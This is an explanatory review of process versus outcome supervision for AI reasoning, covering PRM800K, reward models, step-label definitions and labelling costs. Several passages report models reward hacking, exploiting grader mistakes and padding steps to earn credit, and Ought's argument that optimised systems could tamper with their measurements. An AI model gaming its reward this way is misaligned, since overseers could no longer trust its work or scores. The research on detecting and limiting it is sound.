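# Process labels for AI reasoning: what they cost, what they miss and how models learn to pad for them

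## What process labels are and why people pay for them

A process label is a judgement, by a person or a machine, on a single step of an AI model's work, whereas an outcome label covers only the final result. A language model that solves a mathematics problem, repairs a program or researches a question usually writes out its reasoning before it gives a result, so a grader can judge the reasoning, the result or both. Developers use both kinds of label to train models and to choose among a model's answers. Process labels usually cost more, and since 2022 researchers have disagreed about what developers gain from the extra spending.

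### One wrong line in a short solution

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) includes a solution to an easy problem. In a class of 30 students, 20 score 80 on a test, 8 score 90 and 2 score 100. What is the class average? The answer is 84, but a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 got 83.33. Its shortened work was as follows:

| Line | What the model wrote | Process label |
|---|---|---|
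| 1 | The total is 80 × 20 + 90 × 8 + 100 × 2 | correct |
| 2 | That equals 80 × (20 + 1) + 90 × 8 + 100 | incorrect |
| 3 | 1680 + 720 + 100 = 2500 | none |
| 4 | 2500 ÷ 30 = 83.33 | none |

Line 2 has 21 scores of 80 and one of 100, instead of 20 and two, so the total is 20 points too low. The arithmetic in lines 3 and 4 is correct but uses the wrong total. A grader who gives an outcome label only compares the final answer, 83.33, with the correct answer, 84, and marks the solution wrong. A grader who gives process labels marks line 1 right and line 2 wrong. The last two lines have no label because the labellers who worked for Lightman and colleagues stopped at the first mistake. Other researchers mark everything after the mistake as wrong too.

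Graders divide a model's work into steps, and each line here is one step. When the model acts as an agent, running programs or searching files, a step is often one tool call. A model's chain of thought is the text it writes while working toward an answer. Its trajectory is the whole sequence of steps on one task, along with any actions and tool outputs.

A model produces too many solutions in training for developers to pay people to read them all, so they usually train a second model to grade the solutions instead. A process reward model (PRM) learns from process labels and scores each step of a new solution, while an outcome reward model (ORM) learns from outcome labels and scores the whole solution. Developers can also prompt an ordinary language model to grade the work without special training, in which case it is called an LLM judge. For work without a single right answer, such as a research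 report, they may give the judge a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria to check. The model being trained, whose work these graders assess, is called the policy.

The simplest use of a score is best-of-N selection, which leaves the policy unchanged. The policy writes N solutions to a problem, and the developer keeps the one that the reward model scores highest.

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes several solutions to the same problem, and a grader gives each a numerical reward. The training program then adjusts the policy to make solutions with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely. GRPO, a widely used method described in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), weights each solution by its advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose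 that two of eight attempts at the class-average problem reach 84 and receive a reward of 1, while the other six receive 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes all the text in the higher-reward solutions more likely, whether or not it helped to produce the answer.

### The case for grading steps

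Under an outcome reward, every word of a solution carries the same advantage, so line 1 of the class-average solution loses probability along with line 2, even though line 1 is correct. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) describes a worse case, in which every attempt at a problem fails. All the rewards are then equal, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from those attempts. In its tests, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, a family of open models, earned no reward on 45.6% of problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems, and on 82.9% of those in a harder collection. One pass of ordinary reinforcement learning reduced these figures only to 39.9% and 78.2%.

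Step scores can still separate one failed attempt from another. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a process reward as a sum over the steps, r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, so an attempt that goes wrong late can earn more than one that goes wrong immediately. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) gives an example from a programming task. The outcome reward was −1 for the untrained agent and for two later versions, while the share of work stages with a good label rose from 2 of 8 to 4 of 7 and then 5 of 6. The next version solved the task. This is a single case that the researchers picked for display, but it illustrates what people hope to get from process labels.

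Process labels also catch right answers that rest on wrong reasoning. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. The task is to find how many masks he uses every two days. The model wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day", added that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2 and answered 12, which is correct. An outcome label gives this solution full marks, and reinforcement learning on outcomes would train the model to write more solutions like it.

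AI safety researchers had a broader argument, which Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun set out in an essay for Ought (2022), a research non-profit. Engineers had no record of success with similar telescopes, but they expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood the plan and the parts. Stuhlmüller and Byun wanted people to be able to trust AI systems on the same grounds. Many important tasks, such as forecasting over decades or setting policy, don't produce results soon enough to train on. And if developers optimise a capable system hard enough for measured results, it will eventually improve the measurements by illegitimate means, such as compromising the sensors, wherever that is easier than doing the work.

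Uesato and colleagues make the second point more precisely. If a company trains an assistant on its users' overall satisfaction, training may favour actions that nudge users towards wants that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rate each action on its own merits, a later shift in users' tastes adds nothing to the reward for the action that caused it, so training does not favour the action for causing that shift. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that such actions remain possible.

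Ought acknowledged that training a whole system end to end on results can almost always beat process supervision on any one metric, and that end-to-end systems had already displaced more structured ones in computer vision and language processing. A safer method that performs worse tends to go unused, so adoption of process supervision depended largely on whether it could compete on accuracy.

### Two early experiments

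Two studies, one from DeepMind and one from OpenAI, shaped that debate. Their models are several generations old, and newer models long ago surpassed their scores, but people still cite the studies as the evidence that process labels work.

Uesato and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They measured two error rates. Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong final answer. Reasoning error, which they call trace error, is the share of correctly answered problems in which human annotators found at least one wrong step. The policy generated 96 solutions per problem, and the researchers used either a majority vote or a reward model to select which to keep. Training the policy to imitate human-written solutions counts as process supervision here, because those solutions show it what every step should look like.

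| Training of the policy | Choice of solution | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
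| Imitation, then reinforcement learning against an ORM | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning against a PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The kind of supervision made little difference to final answers (23.5% against 22.3% under a majority vote) but a large difference to reasoning (19.8% against 11.4%). The reasoning gap was nearly as wide when an outcome reward model chose the solutions. Process labels are therefore worth paying for only if the user needs the explanation as well as the answer, as a maths teacher would.

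The lower rows complicate this, because with a policy that had already imitated human solutions, the ORM did about as well as the PRM without ever seeing a step label. Uesato and colleagues found that the ORM's predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. They guessed that such a model finds it easier to recognise a sound step than to work out the answer. They also warned that this may hold only in fields like mathematics, where bad steps seldom lead to good answers. The reasoning error rates are rough, since they come from only 200 problems per model. The 3.5% could be as low as 0.5% or as high as 6.5%, depending on whether both annotators or only one had to object, so the differences between 3.4%, 3.5% and 3.8% are too small to support a ranking.

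The last row shows actual training against step scores, but for only five rounds. In each round, the policy proposed 96 continuations at every step, the program kept the one with the highest PRM score, and the policy then learned to imitate the finished solutions. This training performed as well as training against the ORM.

OpenAI's study, about six months later, used a stronger model, harder problems and many more labels. Lightman and colleagues trained a PRM on PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 step labels from human labellers. They trained an ORM on roughly ten times as many solutions, using checks of the final answers. A fixed model then wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems held out from training, and each reward model ranked them. The PRM's score for a solution is the product of its step scores, which estimates the chance that every step is correct. Ten steps scored at 0.98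 each give a solution score of 0.82, but changing one step's score to 0.05 lowers it to 0.04.

Best-of-N selection with the PRM solved 78.2% of the 500 problems. The ORM did slightly better than a majority vote, and the PRM's lead over both grew as N rose. On 234 questions from exams too recent for the models to have seen, the PRM scored 72.9% when selecting from 100 solutions, compared with 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for a majority vote.

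Because the two reward models had learned from different solutions, Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller, cleaner comparison. They used the large PRM in place of human labellers and trained small reward models on identical solutions with different kinds of label. Process labels worked better at every quantity of data. The same results may explain why DeepMind, with only 1,560 annotated solutions, found the two kinds of label about equal. A few process labels perform about as well as a great many outcome labels, and the advantage of process labels appears as their number grows.

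Researchers call the performance lost by using a safer method an alignment tax. Process supervision had the better safety argument and also found more right answers than outcome supervision, so Lightman and colleagues wrote of a "negative alignment tax". OpenAI's public announcement of the work, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), qualifies the phrase with "at least in the math domain".

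OpenAI left out a larger proviso when it told the public that process supervision "directly trains the model" to produce reasoning that people endorse. Lightman and colleagues state plainly that they did no reinforcement learning, and no policy in their experiment was trained this way. They had the PRM rank solutions from a fixed model, which had never adapted to the PRM's scores. Even then the PRM made mistakes, such as passing a probability solution that had counted only half of the favourable cases. In reinforcement learning, a policy would earn reward each time an error like that got past the PRM, and would make the error more often. The 78.2% is good evidence that a PRM can pick out sound solutions, but it is no evidence about what happens when a policy trains against step scores.

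### Process labels in 2026

Most progress in reasoning models since then has come from reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers, where a program compares the model's result with the known one or runs its code against tests. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried PRMs early in its work on R1, an influential 2025 reasoning model, but dropped them. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek's researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether one was correct, and they expected a model-based step reward to lead to reward hacking. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) uses that term for a model that exploits flaws in the reward to score highly without doing what people wanted. Some developers still leave out step rewards. *BIRD-RL* (2026), on agents that debug database queries, reports that additional proxy rewards led to reward hacking,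 and its final training stage rewards only the finished solution.

Other projects use process labels alongside a check of the final answer. In the training of *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a model for scientific work, a verifier decides whether the agent has solved the task, and a separate annotator penalises individual messages for definite faults such as an invalid or repeated tool call. The penalty can cancel or reverse the credit that a faulty message would otherwise get from a successful session. Agrawal and colleagues use a process reward model only when every sampled answer to a problem has failed. Proofs often have no final answer to compare, so for *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) DeepSeek went back to grading the reasoning, using a model trained to find faults in proofs.

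Outside training, process reward models (PRMs) rank finished solutions and guide searches through unfinished ones. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) catalogues both uses. In *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) have a model rewrite its solution from the weakest step onwards, but they still call reliable process labels the central bottleneck.

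Process labels come less and less from people. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, compared graders on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step in a solution or confirming that there is none. An older PRM trained on the human labels in PRM800K scored 56.5 out of 100. GPT-5.4-Instruct and Claude-4.7-Opus, given only a prompt to act as judges, scored about 79. A small grader that Fan and colleagues trained only on outcome labels scored 85.2. The graders use different base models, so the gaps between scores don't measure how much the labels are worth, but a developer can now get a good step grader for mathematics without buying any human step labels.

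Process labels still have three drawbacks. Checking steps takes people a lot of time, and often takes machines a lot of compute. The written steps may not be the computation that produced the answer; Uesato and colleagues cautioned in 2022 that most of a model's reasoning happens inside the network, where graders can't see it. And a model rewarded for each step or rubric item can learn to write more steps and mention more items even when a short, sound solution would be enough.

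## What a step label is supposed to say

Developers have to decide what a step label means before they can buy labels or train on them. "Is this step good?" can mean at least four different questions, and the answers often conflict.

The Game of 24, a number puzzle, shows the differences. The player combines four numbers, using each once, to make 24. With 4, 5, 6 and 7, one solution is 5 + 7 = 12, then 12 − 6 = 6, then 6 × 4 = 24. A step is valid if it follows without error from the problem and the earlier steps. It makes progress if it moves the work towards a solution, as 5 + 7 = 12 does here. Its value is the probability that the solver will finish correctly from that point. It is economical if it was worth its length.

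Unlike the others, value depends on which solver continues the solution. The value after step t is P(correct final answer | problem, s₁, …, s_t) for a particular solver, so the same half-finished solution has a higher value for a strong model than for a weak one. Value also describes the whole partial solution rather than its latest step, so it stays high after a pointless remark near the end of a sound solution.

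In their survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) make similar distinctions. They treat progress and value as two readings of "utility", and call a step redundant if removing it would not affect the reasoning.

### Five awkward steps

| Step in the puzzle with 4, 5, 6 and 7 | Validity | Progress | Value | Economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True but idle restatement: "The numbers are 4, 5, 6 and 7" | Yes | None | Unchanged | Poor |
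| Wrong step that the solver later corrects: "5 + 7 = 13" | No | None | High only if the solver tends to catch its mistakes | Poor |
| Promising approach that fails: "4 × 6 = 24" | Yes | None | Zero unless the solver abandons it | Poor in hindsight |
| Correct leap over three lines: "(5 + 7 − 6) × 4 = 24" | Yes, if the grader accepts unshown work | Finishes the puzzle | As high as possible | Good |
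| Valid step from an earlier error: "13 − 6 = 7", after "5 + 7 = 13" | Follows, but from a false line | None | Low unless the solver goes back | Poor |

The third row is the hardest to label. Multiplying 4 by 6 reaches the target at once, but the player must still use 5 and 7, and no way of doing so ends at 24. The arithmetic is correct, and a sensible player might well try this step first. Whether a labeller should mark down a reasonable attempt because it failed depends on what the labels are for, and more careful checking won't settle it.

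A step that leaps over part of the reasoning raises a different problem. Lee and Hockenmaier treat this under a separate criterion, coherence, which requires the earlier steps to supply whatever a step needs. They found no consensus on how much a model may leave out. Two teams that annotated the same collection of science explanations disagreed about whether the line "A part of something is present in that something" was necessary. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instructed annotators to count a missing justification as an error if the solution's validity depended on it, so they could mark a leap as an error when another grader would reward it for brevity.

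These conflicts are common on hard problems, where a grader who looks for errors will often disagree with one who checks the final answer. Among ProcessBench solutions that reached the correct answer, human experts found errors in 3.5% of those for grade-school problems and 51.8% of those for problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level collection.

Graders trained for one target also transfer imperfectly to another. Lee and Hockenmaier compared published scores for finding errors, which tests validity, with scores for picking solutions that have the right answer, which tests something closer to value. The two sets of scores were loosely related (R² = 0.69). Among graders built on the same base model, those trained on value labels were much worse at finding errors than those trained on validity labels. Researchers still often train graders on one kind of label and test them on the other. Using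 the single name "process reward model" for different kinds of grader encourages this. Zheng and colleagues' survey of such models, for example, includes scorers that predict correctness, plausibility, progress or future success.

### When a machine can check every step

Validity is the easiest of the four to determine. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends replacing judgements about whether a step looks plausible with mechanical checks wherever they exist, such as redoing the arithmetic, replaying an agent's tool calls or running a proof checker.

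Formal proof is the extreme case, because a computer checks every step. The publication Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had used the company's model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and released it on 20 November 2026. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing computer-checked proofs, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A version of 76,000 lines appeared five days after the release. Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, confirmed both versions with computer checks, described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

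Every step of both proofs is valid, although one proof is more than 220 times as long as the other. The line count alone does not show that any of the longer proof is unnecessary, since formal proofs can be long for many reasons. But a developer who wants short proofs as well as correct ones has to measure length or redundancy separately, because even a perfect validity check measures neither.

### What labellers have been told to mark

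The labellers who produced PRM800K for Lightman and colleagues could mark a step positive, neutral or negative. Their instructions define a neutral step as appropriate, reasonable, correct and easy to verify. A positive step is all of that and also makes progress. Everything else is negative. Under these definitions, the idle restatement is neutral and 5 + 7 = 12 is positive. A leap may be negative even when it is correct, if a labeller cannot easily verify it.

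Elsewhere Lightman and colleagues describe neutral more loosely, as a label for ambiguous steps, including poor suggestions that are technically valid. Having a third label let them postpone the decision about such steps until they scored solutions. They then tried both readings, combining the step scores either by multiplying them or by taking the lowest:

| Treatment of neutral steps | Product of step scores | Lowest step score |
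|---|---|---|
| Counted as positive | 78.2% | 77.6% |
| Counted as negative | 77.4% | 77.8% |

The figures are the share of 500 test problems solved by best-of-N selection. The largest gap, 0.8 points, is four problems, so the choice hardly mattered for ranking finished solutions. It mattered more when people built solutions one step at a time. In the first phase of labelling, each solution continued from a positive step, or from a neutral one if there was no positive step. Lightman and colleagues found that solutions often got stuck in "endless sequences of neutral steps" that were reasonable but made little progress.

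Uesato and colleagues combined two targets in one label. Their annotators looked for the first "major mistake", defined as a step that contained incorrect information or that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. The first criterion is validity, and the second is close to value. An annotator who applied this definition to the puzzle would have to mark 4 × 6 = 24 as a major mistake, even though the arithmetic is correct.

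Both teams labelled only as far as the first error, and many later datasets are labelled the same way. Zheng and colleagues explain why with an example. Suppose a solver calculates x = 2 when x is really 3. The algebra that follows may obey every rule but use the wrong number, so labellers could reasonably disagree about whether it is correct.

The usual fix is to label the solution so far instead of the individual step. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) sets the label y_t to 1 if the first t steps contain an error and 0 otherwise. An error in the first t steps is also in the first t + 1, so once the label turns to 1, it stays there (y_t ≤ y_{t+1}). The sequence of labels therefore records only the position of the first error.

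Lightman and colleagues also had practical reasons to stop labeling at the first mistake. When there is no easy answer to check, finding that mistake takes a person about as much work as deciding whether the whole solution is right. Stopping there also made their comparison with outcome labels fairer, because both kinds of label give the same information about a correct solution, and for an incorrect one the process label adds only the location of the first mistake.

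### Reasoning that goes back on itself

The first-error rule suits a model that writes a solution straight through and seldom recovers from a mistake, but reasoning models can backtrack. In an example from *DeepSeek-R1*, the model squares both sides of an equation with nested square roots, rearranges, writes "Wait, wait" and starts again from the original equation. It learned to do this from rewards for correct answers and for following a required format, without any labels on its reasoning.

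If such a model writes "5 + 7 = 13", notices the mistake and goes on to solve the puzzle, the first-error rule still marks everything from the mistake onwards as wrong, including the correction. A value label may instead mark the mistaken step as good, because the solver usually recovers. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) treats this as a labelling error, and discounts a correct answer as evidence for a step if the solver reached it by explicitly correcting that step.

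Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, measured the effect on three published PRMs. They collected solutions that all had correct final answers. In one set every step was correct, while in the other the model had made mistakes and then corrected them. The figures show how often each PRM accepted the solution as correct:

| PRM | No mistakes | Mistakes, then corrected |
|---|---|---|
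| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

Yang and colleagues interpret the drops as a weakness of the PRMs, but whether they are depends on what the PRMs are meant to judge. Under the first-error rule, a solution with a wrong line counts as wrong, so a PRM trained on such labels should reject it. The drops do show that these PRMs are poorly suited to a user who wants the right answer and doesn't mind a mistake along the way.

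Yang and colleagues proposed two rules for labelling steps after the first error. A step that builds on a mistake is incorrect, and a step that corrects the mistake or starts a new, error-free approach is correct. Under the first rule, "13 − 6 = 7" in the fifth row of the earlier table counts as incorrect. They had a language model apply the rules and trained a PRM on the resulting labels. When the PRM chose among 64 solutions to each problem in a 500-problem MATH test, it found the right answer 81.6% of the time, compared with 77.8% for the best of five rivals. On a set of recent competition problems, it only tied with one of them.

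Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, build recovery into the score. Their PRM estimates two probabilities at each step: α, that the step breaks reasoning that was sound until then, and β, that it repairs reasoning that was not. If p is the probability that the work has no unresolved error, then

p_t = p_{t−1}(1 − α_t) + (1 − p_{t−1})β_t.

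If p starts at 1 and the solver writes "5 + 7 = 13", with α = 0.9, p drops to 0.1. If the solver then writes "No, that is 12", with α = 0.05 and β = 0.8, p rises to about 0.82. Setting β to zero gives the older rule, under which p can never rise. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025), for example, keeps the score low after the first error. When Gan and colleagues removed repair from their PRM, accuracy fell from 72.2% to 68.9% in a search guided by its scores, and from 65.4% to 63.2% in reinforcement learning that used them.

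### Where one step ends and the next begins

All of these labels also depend on how someone divides the text into steps. If the passage "5 + 7 = 13. No, 12. Then 12 − 6 = 6." is treated as one step, a labeller might pass it because it reaches the right answer. If it is split into three, the first step is an error, so all three fail under the first-error rule.

Line breaks are the most common boundary between steps. Lightman and colleagues trained their model to write one step per line, which made its solutions easy to split. Zheng and colleagues found that some other models put blank lines between fragments too short to judge, while others ran several deductions together in one paragraph, so they removed all the line breaks and had a language model insert new ones. Yang and colleagues instead trained the model that wrote the solutions to divide its work by meaning. In an experiment with tree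 search, DeepSeek's researchers prompted a model to mark its reasoning steps with tags.

An agent's tool calls have clearer boundaries, and a program can often check their results. But a call that runs without an error may have been unnecessary, and several successful calls may be part of a bad plan, which a label on any one call would not catch.

Dividing the same text into more steps can change a solution's score. If the score is the product of the step scores and each step scores 0.98, a solution scores 0.82 as ten steps and 0.67 as twenty. Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that their product slightly disfavours solutions with more steps. In training, the policy also controls where steps begin and end. In one run recorded in the *Logs of PURE*, a project on training with PRMs, the policy ended up writing each answer as a single very long step.

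### DeepSeek's objections

DeepSeek gave three reasons for dropping PRMs, two of which were that steps are hard to define and hard to judge. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) adds that automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. The third reason is that a model-based PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it to keep up takes more compute and complicates the whole process.

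This passage makes a limited case against process labels, though people sometimes cite it as a verdict against them. The researchers write that their failures do not show that PRMs cannot work. They consider PRMs good at ranking finished solutions and guiding searches, but object that the benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning was small for the computation it took. They give no measurements from those trials. The point about reward hacking also applies to outcome models. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the team avoided both outcome and process neural reward models for reasoning tasks. Its rule-based alternative worked, and accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

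The objection about defining steps still holds outside fields with natural units, such as lines of formal proof. The objection about judging steps has weakened in mathematics, where graders now find first errors far more reliably than they did in 2024. But their ProcessBench scores somewhat overstate their ability, because Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the solutions they collected, nearly all because the experts could not agree on a label.

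Several teams have since challenged the claim that reward hacking is inevitable. *Stop Summation* (2025) attributes the problem mainly to adding up step rewards, and instead judges a partial solution by the lowest reward still to come. On their project page, Cheng, Li and colleagues report that a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 48.3% accuracy with outcome rewards alone, 49.3% with step rewards alone and 53.3% with both. Training on step rewards alone still ended in reward hacking, but checking final answers on a tenth of the problems kept training stable for 500 updates.

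In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) trained a process reward model (PRM) without human labels or known answers. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with this PRM as the reward improved accuracy by 4% over training on checked answers. Reward hacking was rarer and milder than with a conventionally trained PRM, but it still occurred.

Gan and colleagues used step scores only on problems where every attempt had failed. Their policy averaged 65.4% over six mathematics tests, compared with 63.0% for training on outcomes alone. All of the gain came from AIME, where accuracy was 38.9% instead of 23.3%. Both methods averaged about 71% on the other five tests. In the same experiment, a policy trained with a conventional PRM, itself trained on PRM800K labels, scored 59.0%, slightly below its 59.2% before training.

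## What it costs people to label steps

PRM800K, the dataset behind many process reward models, is the best-documented case of people labelling a model's reasoning by hand. Lightman and colleagues built it at OpenAI and published how many labels they collected, how they vetted the labellers and how much of the work they discarded.

### How OpenAI collected PRM800K

The labellers produced 1,085,590 step labels on 101,599 solutions, or about 11 per solution. The researchers kept about 800,000 of these labels for training, covering 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. They discarded the rest, roughly a quarter, because those labels served only to check the labellers or came from tasks that a labeller couldn't complete.

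Every labeller took a 30-question screening test before the main phase. The researchers had already marked which steps in the test solutions a labeller could reasonably call wrong, and they admitted only people who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. Later they mixed 10 to 20 more test problems into each round, dropped labellers whose labels got too much worse, and wrote teaching material about common mistakes. Labellers could see the correct final answer, which sometimes cleared up their misunderstandings. They did not get a worked solution, because the researchers didn't want to bias them towards one method.

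The first phase produced only about 40,000 labels. Labellers graded several versions of each step, and the solution continued from one they approved. If every version was bad, they could write a step themselves. Many of the versions were repetitive, and labellers spent a lot of time on long, uninteresting solutions. Some solutions stalled in neutral steps, and others went wrong so often that a person had to supervise them constantly.

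For the remaining 95% of the data, the model wrote whole solutions in advance, and a labeller read each one up to the first bad step. In each of ten rounds, the researchers used their best PRM so far to rank the model's solutions, gave labellers the highest-ranked ones that had a wrong final answer, and then retrained the PRM on all the labels to date.

Only 13% of the solutions in this second phase ended correctly, compared with 85% in the first. Although the researchers had picked the solutions for being wrong, 74% of the labelled steps were correct. A solution that first goes wrong at its fourth step, for example, yields three labels for correct steps and one for the mistake.

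### Choosing solutions to save labels

Active learning means choosing to label the examples a model should learn most from. If a PRM gives a high score to a solution with a wrong answer, it must have misjudged at least one step, so labeling that solution will correct it. The PRM learns much less from a solution with an obvious mistake. This method requires an easy way to tell that the answer is wrong. A program can check answers to most competition problems against known ones, but a legal opinion or a research plan has no known answer to check against.

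Lightman and colleagues estimate that active learning made each label about 2.6 times as useful. They could not afford to run the comparison with human labellers, so they used their finished large PRM to label the solutions instead. They first trained a small PRM on one solution per problem and used it to score 1,000 more solutions to each problem. They then built training sets from the scored solutions, with 80% made up of the most convincing wrong ones and 20% of the most convincing of the rest, right or wrong. After labelling these sets with the large PRM, they trained new small PRMs on them. They plotted how well the new PRMs picked correct solutions as the training sets grew, and compared the slope with the one for randomly chosen solutions.

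The figure therefore comes from a simulated labeller, and it counts labels, not hours. A convincing mistake probably takes a person longer to find than a clumsy one, which would reduce the saving. The simulation also left out a step the researchers had used with people, retraining the small PRM between rounds of collection. When they tried including it, training became unstable for reasons they couldn't diagnose, and the results were no better. The model trained on the largest simulated set also scored slightly below the trend, perhaps because that set used a fifth of all the available solutions, which left less variety to choose from.

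Later projects have applied the same idea to the labels themselves. In their survey of process reward models, Zheng and colleagues describe ActPRM, a system that uses a human labeler only when its automatic signals are uncertain.

### A formula for the bill

A simple formula gives the cost of the labelling itself:

cost = (trajectories × steps per trajectory × time per step × hourly wage) ÷ share of labels kept

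The trajectories here are the ones the developer wants to end up with, so dividing by the share kept adds the cost of the discarded work.

Assuming that a PRM800K labeller took 20 seconds per step and earned $30 an hour, the 1,085,590 labels would take about 6,000 hours and cost about $181,000. That is about 17 cents per label, or 23 cents per label kept, because the total includes labels that the researchers discarded. If the 2.6-fold gain over random selection also held for human labels, getting the same benefit with random selection would have cost about $470,000.

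Agents are more expensive to check. Suppose a developer wants labels on 100,000 agent trajectories of 100 steps each, and a specialist who earns $100 an hour needs one minute per step. Labeling the ten million steps would take about 167,000 hours, or 83 years of full-time work, and cost $16.7 million before anyone discards a label. If the developer had to discard as large a share of the labels as Lightman and colleagues did, the cost would rise to about $22.6 million.

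The number of steps is hard to limit because models write more of them on harder problems. In *ProJudge* (2025), which collected labelled solutions in several scientific subjects, solutions to competition mathematics problems had as many as 512 steps. The formula also leaves out the cost of recruiting and training annotators. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) reports that training the people hired to correct detailed descriptions of videos cost more than anything else, including the annotation.

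### What labelling projects have measured

Four projects from 2025 give figures for labelling long or difficult work. Pandit, Xu and colleagues, in *Hard2Verify*, had mathematicians grade solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad problems. He, Li and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, paid graduates to grade reasoning models' long chains of thought. Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, in *TRAIL*, labelled errors made by agents that answered research questions or repaired software. Zhang, Yin and colleagues, in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, looked for the step that caused teams of agents to fail.

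| Project | Material | What people marked | Effort per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandit and colleagues | Olympiad solution, about 9 steps | Every step | More than 2.5 hours |
| He and colleagues | Chain of thought, about 16 sections | Every section | $15 |
| Deshpande and colleagues | Agent's research, about 8 operations | Every operation | 110 minutes |
| Deshpande and colleagues | Agent's software repair, about 33 operations | Every operation | 120 minutes |
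| Zhang and colleagues | Failed run by a team of agents | One decisive step | 27 minutes |

Labeling the olympiad solutions took about 16 minutes per step, including three rounds of review. That is 48 times the 20 seconds assumed for PRM800K. The graders also had to check that each claim had enough support and that the model had stated and applied every theorem correctly, so a step could fail even if its conclusion was true.

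He and colleagues got their cost down to $15 by having people label sections of reasoning instead of individual steps. A long chain of thought has too many steps for people to label comfortably, and many are trivial, so they had GPT-4 group the steps into sections that each dealt with one subtask. The annotators judged that 27% of the sections they were paid to read were redundant and contributed nothing to the solution.

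Much of the time Deshpande and colleagues report was spent checking the labels. The first reading took 30 minutes for a research trajectory and 40 for a software one, and each of four rounds of verification added 20 minutes. On the first reading alone, annotators needed about 3.6 minutes per operation for research and 1.2 for software, so the minute per step assumed above is a little low. *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost at $38 per trajectory, assuming a wage of $20 an hour. At $100 an hour, labeling 100,000 such trajectories would cost about $19 million, even though they have far fewer steps than the 100 in the earlier example.

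Zhang and colleagues asked annotators to mark only the decisive error in each failed run, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts still spent 84 hours on 184 failures, because they had to follow each run to decide which mistake mattered. If an agent had failed to find something on the web, the annotator had to visit the same sites to see whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. The experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

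### What experts charge to write rubrics

With a rubric, people write the grading criteria instead of grading each answer. A developer can use the same rubric for any number of answers to a task and spread its cost across them, whereas a step label applies to only one solution. But rubrics for professional work have to be written by professionals.

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, is the best-known example. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations. The median conversation has 11 criteria, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a similar test in Chinese with 30 criteria for each of 2,500 cases.

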